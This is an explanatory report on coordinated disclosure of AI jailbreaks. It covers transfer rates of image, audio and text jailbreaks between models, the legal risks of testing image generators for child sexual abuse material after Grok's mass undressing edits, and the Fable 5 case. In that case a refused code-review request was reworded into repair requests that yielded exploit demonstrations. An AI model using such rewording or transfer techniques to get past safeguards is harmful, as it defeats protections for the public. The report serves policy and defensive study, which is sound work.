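CERT/CC also had some preparation for AI cases. Carnegie Mellon University, which houses it, has run an AI security incident response team alongside it since 2023. The team focuses on systems used by defence and national security organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. It treats adversarial weaknesses in machine learning as vulnerabilities, as well as ordinary software faults. In its disclosure guide, CERT/CC has extended its list of difficulties with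 internet-connected devices to cover AI. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, told Carnegie Mellon University that people who report AI flaws often tell only one vendor and don't check whether others share the weakness. She also said that CERT/CC could issue CVE numbers for flaws reported through FLARE-AI, which would fill one of the gaps in the April note.

The bigger gap is that the note reports no verified fix. Nine attempts are usually enough to get at least one success from a jailbreak that works three times in ten. Repeating that for each of the 15 combinations of jailbreak and service would have taken 135 attempts, perhaps a day's work for one person. If every attempt had failed, a reworded jailbreak might still have worked, but a single success would have disproved any claim that the service was fixed. The Hacker News covered the note the following week and also reported no retest.

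The companies also had no common deadline. CERT/CC published about all of them on the same day, but if 45 days is a reasonable time for a repair, X had well under half of that. DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral release open-weight models too, and CERT/CC gave no advice to people who run those models.

### Image jailbreaks: the failure of 2024

Typed jailbreaks transfer fairly easily between chatbots, presumably because competing chatbots have all learned to follow the same kinds of sentences. Altered images transfer less easily, since their effect can depend on fine detail that each model processes differently.

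Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models that take in pictures and text. They altered images until each one jailbroke a chosen model, then tried it on other models. They used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and useful the answers were. Every image worked on the model it was made for, across many requests, but showed little or no transfer to other models. An image made to jailbreak eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

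The exceptions were models that began from identical parts and differed only in having extra training data. An image made for one of these raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original target. Further training weakened the effect. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the same model scored about 40% with the image and about 30% without it. Transfer became strong only when the researchers had eight near-copies of the target to work with. Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not claiming that transferable image attacks don't exist.

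Many companies adapt the same open-weight model, so near-copies are common among deployed products. An image that bypasses the original model's safeguards may well work on some of those products, even if it fails on every other developer's model.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offered an explanation. Two models can give the same answers while storing information differently inside. A typed sentence reaches both in the same form. A picture reaches the language model only after the connector has converted it into that model's own internal format, so an altered picture behaves like a change to the internal numbers themselves. In a simplified case, where the second model's format is a random rotation of the first's, they worked out how much of an attack's effect carries over:

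Average size of the effect on the second model, as a share of the first ≈ √(2 ÷ πH)

Here H is the number of values in the internal format. With 4,096 values, the share is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction. Real models differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula explains why transfer is hard but doesn't predict a rate for any product.

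Their experiments fit the explanation. They compared what the connectors produced from the same pictures and found no two models alike. Text jailbreaks did not always transfer either. When they made some on two models from a set of 16 and tried them on the other 14, success ranged from 0 to 100% and seemed higher between models that shared an underlying language model. Schaeffer worked on both studies, so the second only weakly confirms the first, but another team had independently reported the same failure in 2024. Gupta and colleagues tested only models with a separate encoder and connector, so their result may not hold for newer designs such as Gemma-4 12B. They also suggested that models' internal formats may become more alike as the models grow, which would make image attacks transfer better.

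### Image attacks that did transfer

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (February 2026), Cui, Li and colleagues reported success with a jailbreak image made using one small open model. They tried the image on five other open models with three sets of harmful requests, and tested the approach on three commercial models with a milder mixture of requests. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

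| Target | Requests | No attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | SafeBench | 41% | 71% |
| Five open models | AdvBench | 6% | 52% |
| Five open models | MM-SafetyBench | 35% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Mixed | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Mixed | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mixed | 6% | 16% |

The attack's average success rate on the three commercial models was 32%, but according to the "no attack" column, those models answered 20% of the requests without any attack, so it added only about 12 percentage points. All three were small, cheap models, and in a separate comparison the image transferred less well to larger versions of the same open model, so the results are weak evidence of how the attack would perform on any developer's flagship model.

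The attack also rewords the request, so part of the increase may not come from the picture. Cui and colleagues measured the effect of the wording separately on four of the open models. On SafeBench, the wording alone left the average unchanged at about 41%, so the rise came from the picture. On AdvBench, the wording accounted for more than a third of the rise. They did not report the same comparison for the commercial models.

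They also reproduced Schaeffer and colleagues' 2024 result. An image made by an earlier method succeeded on 98% of SafeBench requests against its original target but averaged only 20% on the other models, which answered more of the requests when there was no attack. The 2024 result was therefore sound for the attacks available at the time, but a developer could not have relied on it two years later.

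Pictures that contain readable words are a separate case. One such attack, which needs a new picture for every request, had an average success rate of 67% on the same five open models in Cui and colleagues' comparison. In *VERA-V* (2025), prompts combining pictures and text also transferred between models. Those made on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62% of the time on one open model, 66% on another and 43% on GPT-4o. The figures don't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the text.

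The highest success rates come from an attack with a different aim. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and counted a success when a model described a different scene that the researchers had chosen. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including 77% on GPT-5.4, 82% on Claude 4.6 and 81% on Gemini 3.1. Two earlier methods averaged 36% and 44%. These results are not jailbreaks, since wrongly describing a picture of a street market, for example, is harmless by itself. But the researchers also got unsafe pictures past content moderation, and found that longer reasoning was not a reliable defence. Developers who use multimodal models to screen pictures could be vulnerable to this even if their chatbots refuse every harmful request.

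### Recordings

The evidence on audio is thinner. In February 2025, *I am bad* (2025) demonstrated jailbreak recordings on one model and left open whether they would work on others. Three months later, *AudioJailbreak* (2025) partly answered this by testing recordings made with each of eight open models. Their success on other models depended on both the source and the target model. On OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, the recordings succeeded at least 13% to 34% of the time, depending on which open model had produced them. They worked less often on Qwen2-Audio than on other targets, and the researchers suspected that its private training data was the reason.

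The similarly named *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) tested seven leading open and closed models and found none robust on every measure. That shows a widespread problem, but it doesn't show that the same recording would work on several models. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a review that also tested ten open models, notes that earlier studies used different models, prompts, numbers of attempts and definitions of success. It remains unclear which attacks exploit sound itself and which would work just as well if typed.

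### When to tell one developer and when to tell all

If a finding depends on something unique to one developer's product, such as how it resizes images or the permissions it gives an agent, it should go only to that developer. Telling every competitor raises the risk of a leak, and most of them would have nothing to fix. If the flaw is in an open-weight model, the companies known to build on that model should also be told.

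Anyone who finds a jailbreak in ordinary language should report it to all the major developers on the same day, whether the words are typed or readable in an image. Some services will be unaffected, but the April case and the tests on open models show that these jailbreaks transfer often enough that waiting to confirm them on each service wastes time. The same probably applies to spoken requests, though nobody has measured well how often they transfer.

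When an attack uses altered pictures or sounds, the tester should tell the original developer at once. Somebody should then try the same input on models from at least two unrelated developers before telling everyone. One clear success is enough to tell everyone, but the attack must succeed more often than the same requests do without it, because some models answer many harmful requests anyway. A few failures are weak evidence that the attack doesn't work. A tester would need 18 failures in a row to rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate like the 16% that Cui and colleagues measured on Claude 3 Haiku. A coordinator with permission from several developers is better placed to run these tests than a student who could lose their accounts. The coordinator should also record the date and method of every negative result, and test again when a stronger method appears.

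Under this rule, CERT/CC would have written to Meta and X on 6 March along with the others, without first having to confirm that their services were affected.

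## Testing image generators for child sexual abuse material: what the law allows

Coordinated disclosure depends on evidence that a tester can keep, send to the developer and use again to check the fix. If an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the evidence is a picture that is illegal to make and usually illegal to hold, even for a tester who wants the flaw fixed. At the end of December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began producing huge numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, including children. Britain had announced a scheme about seven weeks earlier to let approved organisations test for this kind of failure, but it does not appear to have authorised any by October 2026.

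### Why holding the evidence can be a crime

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats reports of child sexual abuse images as strict-liability cases and warns that even possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal. Strict liability usually means that a prosecutor doesn't have to prove guilty intent. The term is slightly too strong here, because US federal law punishes people who knowingly produce, send or hold the images, and English courts require a deliberate act. But a red teamer who asks a model for an illegal picture acts deliberately and knows what the picture will show, and wanting to make the product safer is not in itself a defence.

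In Britain, whether a computer made the picture makes little legal difference. Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs" in 1994, as Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains, so the Act covers anything that looks like a photograph. A 2009 law covers images that don't, such as cartoons. Daniel Jackson, a criminal lawyer quoted in the same article, said that it can be unclear which law applies to a very realistic picture with recognisably artificial features. A tester could be prosecuted under either law for holding such a picture.

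English law gives someone who possesses an image a defence if they can prove a legitimate reason for having it. The defence for making an image is narrower and applies only if making it was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Courts treat saving a file as making an image, so a tester who takes a screenshot may need the narrower defence as well. A company could argue that red teaming prevents crime, but it would have to do so in court, after prosecutors had charged its staff.

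US federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child, and photographs altered to show an identifiable child in a sexual act. People have a defence if they hold fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. This might protect someone who received one illegal picture by accident, but it wouldn't let them show it to the developer. The defence doesn't cover producing images, and it wouldn't help testers measure an attack success rate, which can take dozens of attempts.

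Text-only tests such as Enkrypt AI's avoid the image laws. But in Britain it is also a crime to possess advice or guidance on sexually abusing children, according to the UK government's factsheet on abuse material, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A British company would need legal advice before repeating Enkrypt AI's test and keeping the answers.

### Grok's image editor

On 29 December 2025 X gave its users a Grok feature that altered photographs of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. LexisNexis reports that users could ask it to "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", and Grok posted the results on X. These plain-English requests needed no jailbreak.

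Two organisations estimated how many sexualised images Grok produced. The New York Times (2026) analysed 525,000 images that Grok had posted. It used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 images with the help of AI and used the result to estimate the total.

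| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Dates of those images | 1–7 January | 29 December–8 January |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million in nine days | About 3 million in 11 days |

The newspaper's total comes from The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The two estimates agree fairly well, since almost two million of CCDH's three million images were of women.

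CCDH's figure for children rests on 101 images in its sample. Grok made about 4.6 million images in those 11 days, so:

(101 ÷ 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Accounting for sampling error alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age could matter just as much. If CCDH had wrongly counted an adult as a child in one image per thousand, that would account for 20 of the 101. The figure also isn't a count of crimes, because "sexualised" is a looser test than the ones courts apply. CCDH also didn't assess whether the people pictured had consented to the edits, according to Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. But an error of several thousand wouldn't change the conclusion that the tool had made sexualised images of children in large numbers.

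Counting the illegal images a generator has produced is also legally risky. A researcher in Britain who downloads 20,000 Grok images to study may end up with some that are illegal to possess, and would then have to prove a legitimate reason for having them.

xAI limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. The first change reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool but did nothing to correct it. According to Particle, xAI and X also banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes and blocked the feature in places where it was illegal. But the restrictions applied to X, and the separate Grok app reportedly went on undressing people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

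Several countries banned Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January. In February, creating a sexual image of an adult without consent became an offence in England and Wales, according to Mondaq's *AI‑Generated Indecent Images*. Ofcom has also announced new duties for online platforms, which it expects to take effect in early 2027 if Parliament approves them. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) describes how many platforms will have to compare uploads with a database of known illegal images. That method can't catch a newly generated image, so some platforms will probably also need software that looks for unknown material. The only way to stop such images before anyone sees them is to find the fault in the generator.

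### What lawful tests could have found

CCDH counted only 101 of the 12,995 sexualised images in its sample as showing children. A tester could therefore have found the main fault without risking a breach of child abuse laws. xAI's staff could have taken photographs of consenting adult volunteers, asked the tool to remove their clothes, and counted how often it did. If xAI did run such a test, it still released the tool.

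The danger to children is harder to test directly, so a developer has to use lawful proxies and test the parts of the system separately. It can use ordinary family photographs, with the parents' permission, to check whether its software recognises children in pictures. It can try harmful requests on the request filter while the image generator is disconnected, so that no picture can result. It can use requests about adults to check whether the generator can draw nudity at all. If a tool undresses adults and its age check doesn't work, the developer has enough reason to delay the release without anyone trying the tool on a picture of a child.

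Proxies are much less useful for showing that a product is safe. Suppose the request filter misses 5% of harmful requests and a check on the finished picture also misses 5%. If those misses are unrelated, 0.25% of the requests produce an illegal picture (0.05 × 0.05). If the same unusual requests defeat both checks, up to 5% could. Testing the two checks separately can't show whether the misses are related, and testing them together risks making illegal pictures.

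A product that allows adult nudity is even harder to test this way. The tool should comply with the adult request, so testers can't tell from its response whether it would refuse the same request for a child. Developers also can't easily measure how well the final check blocks child sexual abuse material, because they can't lawfully generate a set of test images.

Some developers work with Thorn, the child-protection non-profit that Mistral mentioned in its response to Enkrypt AI. Thorn supplies software that detects abuse images and advises developers to keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual material in their training data, because a model that has learned both can combine them. Its staff know how offenders word their requests, which helps developers choose better proxies. But hiring an expert doesn't make an illegal test legal, because the expert also needs a legal defence.

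### Britain's authorised testers

On 12 November 2025 the British government proposed authorising particular organisations to run the tests. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and gets them removed, as possible testers. Officials in government departments could also qualify. The press release said developers "can't carry out safety testing" for this material. Hanson (2025), the Home Office minister responsible, wrote more cautiously in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". His version fits the law better, given the existing defence for preventing crime. The scheme would add legal certainty before testing begins.

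The government supported its case with IWF figures showing that reports of AI-generated abuse material had more than doubled, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report is a web page that may hold many files, and the number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, though more of them showed the most severe abuse. But the IWF then identified 6,310 illegal AI images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in the whole of 2025, according to IBTimes UK.

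The proposal became sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. Testers may investigate whether someone built or adapted a technology to create illegal material, or find out whether an ordinary product can create it. The offences include making, holding and distributing indecent images of children, possessing written guidance on abuse, and creating sexual images of adults without consent. An authorised tester could therefore test for all the failures found in Grok, as well as for written answers like those Enkrypt AI collected from Pixtral.

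The section also covers activities "in connection with" testing. This may matter for disclosure, because those activities could include storing a result or sending it to the developer. The regulations will determine whether they do.

Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to cover their costs. They can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), ministers will choose the testers and set detailed conditions without asking Parliament each time, so that they can change the list of testers quickly. A group of experts in AI and child safety will help design rules for protecting the data, preventing leaks and looking after the people who have to see the images. In the House of Lords on 27 November, the government repeated that testing would happen under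 strict conditions, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

The bill became law on 29 April 2026, and the two sections came into force on 29 June. But they only give ministers the power to create the defence, so a red teamer in London has no more protection than before the announcement until the government makes regulations. It still has to write them, consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on devolved matters, get the approval of both Houses of Parliament and authorise the first testers. As of October 2026, it does not appear to have made any regulations.

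Since 29 June, under section 250 of the same Act, a company also commits an offence if one of its senior managers does so while acting within their authority. If a head of safety arranges for illegal images to be made as part of a test, prosecutors could now charge the company too.

The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model for producing abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. Offenders often take an ordinary open-weight model and train it further on abuse images. According to the government's factsheet, the offence is aimed at these offenders rather than at AI developers. A tester might still commit it by adapting an open-weight model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, though the planned defence could cover that experiment.

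The children's charity NSPCC wants testing to be compulsory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. While testing is voluntary, companies that take child safety seriously are the most likely to apply for authorisation, and a company in a hurry to release an image editor could choose not to. The government can reply that it has to make testing legal before it can require it. Section 248 gives ministers a separate power to extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to AI services. They could use it to make developers responsible for preventing child abuse images, which would give reluctant companies a reason to test. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already put draft regulations before Parliament.

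A British authorisation is a defence only against British offences. If an authorised charity in Britain sends an illegal image to an engineer in California, the engineer still has to obey American law. In 2025 the US senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act, a bill that would give some legal protection to developers who search their training data for abuse images. It would not allow anyone to test whether a finished model can produce new abuse images. The European Union bans AI tools for making such imagery from 2 December 2026, which makes it more important for developers to know what their products can do.

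### Reporting the flaw without sending the picture

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found guidance on child sexual abuse material in only one, the AI Incident Database. Google's bounty programme does send people to a separate form for illegal content. Elsewhere, a tester who followed the usual advice and attached a screenshot as proof could commit an offence by sending it and leave the recipient with an illegal file.

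In the first step of FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built, users state whether the flaw involves CSAM, real or synthetic. If it does, the form directs them to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the material, as Zhu and colleagues explain. Child-safety experts had warned the designers that a reporting system could spread illegal images by accident. The risk is particularly high for a form meant to send one report to many organisations, because a single attachment could reach all of them.

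Sending the tester to the police or a hotline such as the IWF, instead of to the developer, limits who sees the image, but the developer may then not hear about the flaw. The police or hotline can deal with the image, but they may not know which model version produced it or have any reason to tell other developers whose products could have the same flaw.

A tester can avoid this by reporting the picture to the authorities and sending the developer only a written report, which gives the product, the model version, the time, the account used and a general description of what the tool produced. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to find the request in its own records. The tester should stop after the first illegal result and ask the authorities what to do with any copy. The report will therefore have no success rate, but the developer can't reasonably dismiss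 it for that, since measuring one would have meant repeating the offence.

This works less well for open-weight models. If a tester runs one on her own computer, the developer has no record of the request, and the only proof is a file that she may not be allowed to keep. A coordinator could normally reproduce the flaw, as CERT/CC did with the ChatGPT jailbreak, but here it would need its own legal defence. An authorised body such as the IWF could instead receive a written description, reproduce the flaw in a secure laboratory, tell every affected developer, and test again after the fix. The British regulations will need to allow it to share the results as well as run the tests.

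## Claude Fable 5: a jailbreak without an agreed measure of severity

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone, and public access did not resume until 1 July. Officials thought the jailbreak threatened national security, while Anthropic thought it was minor, and neither could cite an accepted severity scale. Anthropic has since drafted one, but it covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

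### Three days from release to recall

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, who use it to defend software (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic gave it stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for dangerous cyber work.

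| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells administration officials about its finding |
| 12 June | The government issues an export-control order, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

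Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the two days before the suspension. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that sells access to its models, called officials on the Thursday night. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. One official said the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat.

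The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

CERT/CC normally gives a developer 45 days to repair a flaw. The 90 minutes that Anthropic's source described were for the withdrawal the government wanted, which is quick for a hosted model, so the two periods are not quite comparable. But nobody had agreed beforehand when a jailbreak justifies a withdrawal.

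### What the Amazon researchers did

Anthropic showed Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the ISO standards on disclosure, and she described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but repaired it when they asked for that instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

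A script that tests a repair often tries to trigger the flaw, so the same code can also demonstrate an attack. Security teams call such a demonstration a "proof of concept", and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Amazon was mainly concerned about Fable 5's ability to write them. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic mentioned only that the model had found "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". In a post on 30 June, it added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

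Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration reproduced it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but others supported it. Moussouris expected other leading models to find the same bugs. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had spoken with technical staff involved, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

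The test shows that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker could not get elsewhere, but not what else the technique might have produced. The flaws were either public or planted, and Anthropic called them relatively simple, so a capable model would probably find them even without Mythos's special abilities. Someone would have to try the technique on difficult, unpublished flaws that only Mythos 5 can find to learn whether it gave access to those abilities.

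### Four accounts of one finding

| | What the finding was | What should have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A narrow jailbreak that gave access to routine defensive work | A repair, with the model still available |
| The administration | A break in the guardrails between the public model and Mythos | An immediate fix or withdrawal |
| CNAS | A jailbreak whose severity remained disputed | A standing government process to reproduce and rate it |
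| Moussouris | Ordinary defensive use, not a bypass | No restriction, since any fix would weaken the model for defenders |

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version on X the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Amodei refused, so the administration "reluctantly" issued the order, Tom's Hardware reported. Amodei had argued in three calls with officials that the bypass did not let anyone use the model without its guardrails, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

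Anthropic did not address the alleged refusal in its statement. It said that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Otherwise, it argued, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks. That argument is strong, and *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a proof by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't establish how hard such a prompt is to find or how much harm it can do, so it is no reason to dismiss any particular jailbreak.

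The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took neither side. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that this was the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model, and that in April the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. That jailbreak was much broader than anything Anthropic had acknowledged in Fable 5, but it led to no such order.

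One official answered the charge of inconsistency by telling Axios that other models did not reach the level Mythos had set, so they did not count as national security threats. The administration was judging the jailbreak by what the model behind the guardrails could do, while Anthropic was judging it by what had actually got past them. The administration's cautious view is reasonable for a few days, before anyone knows how far a technique reaches, but it becomes harder to defend once somebody has tested the technique.

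Fable 5 refused a request and then did much of the same job when the researchers reworded it. That is a jailbreak by the usual definition, and Fortune (2026), reporting on Moussouris's review, also called it a jailbreak. Her claim that there was no bypass therefore goes too far. Her better point is that defenders make requests like the second one every day.

### The new filter and its false alarms

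Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases, the model may still give information that is too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so customers can't use it to judge how well the classifier handles others. Resilient Cyber says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, verified the figure. In its own post, Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

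When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws and reproduced the same demonstration in Anthropic's test, so an attacker whose request triggers the filter may still get the same help. This fits Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was minor, but it also means the repair adds little protection against the use that Amazon reported.

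Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. It gives no rate, and even a low one can affect many people. Suppose that one coding request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and that the filter blocks 99% of those and 1% of the honest ones. In a million requests:

Attacks blocked = 100 × 0.99 = 99

Honest requests blocked = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

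That is about 101 honest requests blocked for every attack blocked. Raising the block rate to 99.9% would stop roughly one more attack, while halving the false alarms would spare about 5,000 honest requests. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a developer should publish both rates.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that routine coding and debugging is what defenders do all day, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She also thought other American developers would now adopt oversensitive filters to avoid an order of their own. Resilient Cyber's author ran into the classifiers while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks. Blocked users still get an answer from a good model, so a false alarm harms them less than a flat refusal would.

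### How the draft severity scale works

Anthropic outlined its scale on 30 June and published a longer draft a few days later. Anthropic calls it the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. The top score, 4, is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up an expert, with severe consequences if misused. Output that needs an expert to separate the good answers from the bad scores lower.
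- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. If it works on only one vulnerability, it scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little work it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public one gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, can score 0.

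Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that gives a professional hacker valuable help but takes a very experienced prompter to operate would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

Raters add the four scores, and the total places the jailbreak in one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two examples: a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, of the sort found in tutorials, is CJS-0.

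Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Addition suits a scale of this kind, for the same reason that adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers. If each point multiplies the danger by some factor k, then:

Danger = k^(gain + breadth + ease + discoverability)

Anthropic doesn't give a value for k. The formula is only a way to understand the sum, but it explains why the draft needs a special rule for zero. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no danger, but simple addition could still give it points for being broad, easy and public. Under Anthropic's rule, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring.

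That rule helps only when the gain is exactly zero. A jailbreak with the smallest gain above zero still receives all its points on the other axes. Nobody can then lower the result, because the draft treats the calculated level as a minimum. Raters may raise it, for instance if the model has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others.

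A floor makes sense when the developer does the grading and wants a low grade, but the developer can still get one by scoring the gain as zero. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would be CJS-0, since weaker models could do the same work. The administration would presumably have scored the gain higher, because it believed that the technique reached into Mythos. So the scale wouldn't have ended the argument in June, but it would have narrowed it to a question that testers trusted by both sides could answer by running the same tasks on other models. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes part of the trouble to a clash of personalities, which a severity score can't do much to resolve.

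### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in free software that a huge number of programs use to keep logs. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it at different times.

| | December 2021, before anyone else can find it | Today |
|---|---|---|
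| Tools that can find the flaw | None, by assumption | Every scanner |
| Capability gain | High | Zero |
| Breadth, if the technique finds only this flaw | Zero | Not scored |
| Ease and discoverability | Depend on the technique | Not scored |
| Result | The sum, with good reason to raise it | CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing on both dates, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed. The 2021 case also shows why raters should be allowed to raise a score. A technique that found only Log4Shell would get no points for breadth, even though the flaw exposed an enormous number of computers. The draft lists a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as one reason to assign a higher level.

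Shortly after Log4Shell was published, many computers were still unpatched, but public tools could already find the flaw. A jailbreak would have scored low when Log4Shell was most dangerous, because attackers no longer needed one. That score would be right for the jailbreak, but a hospital deciding what to patch would need a separate score for the flaw itself.

A score that falls over time also gives a developer a reason to delay. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable's abilities within months. If so, a company could dispute a report for half a year, until the capability gain had dropped to zero and no fix was required. Setting the deadline by the score on the day of the report would remove that incentive.

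The moving baseline could cause more trouble when a jailbreak transfers. Suppose two companies release equally capable models and the same prompt jailbreaks both. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an available tool, both can claim the prompt gives attackers nothing new. They would then give the lowest score to the kind of flaw that most needs coordination. The baseline should therefore include only what other models can do without a jailbreak. Anthropic followed this principle on 12 June, when it said that other public models could find the flaws "without requiring a bypass". However, its definition of capability gain doesn't state the principle.

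Discoverability also changes with disclosure. A technique can score 0 on this axis while a trusted tester keeps it secret, and it gets the maximum score once somebody posts it. A developer who sets repair deadlines by the total score would have the least reason to hurry during the embargo, when a repair does the most good. Rating each report as if the technique were about to leak would be safer.

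### CNAS's four axes

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable.

| Anthropic | CNAS | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Unlocks | CNAS rates dangerous content of any kind, not only help with cyberattacks |
| Breadth | Universality | CNAS's highest level covers several fields, such as weapons as well as hacking |
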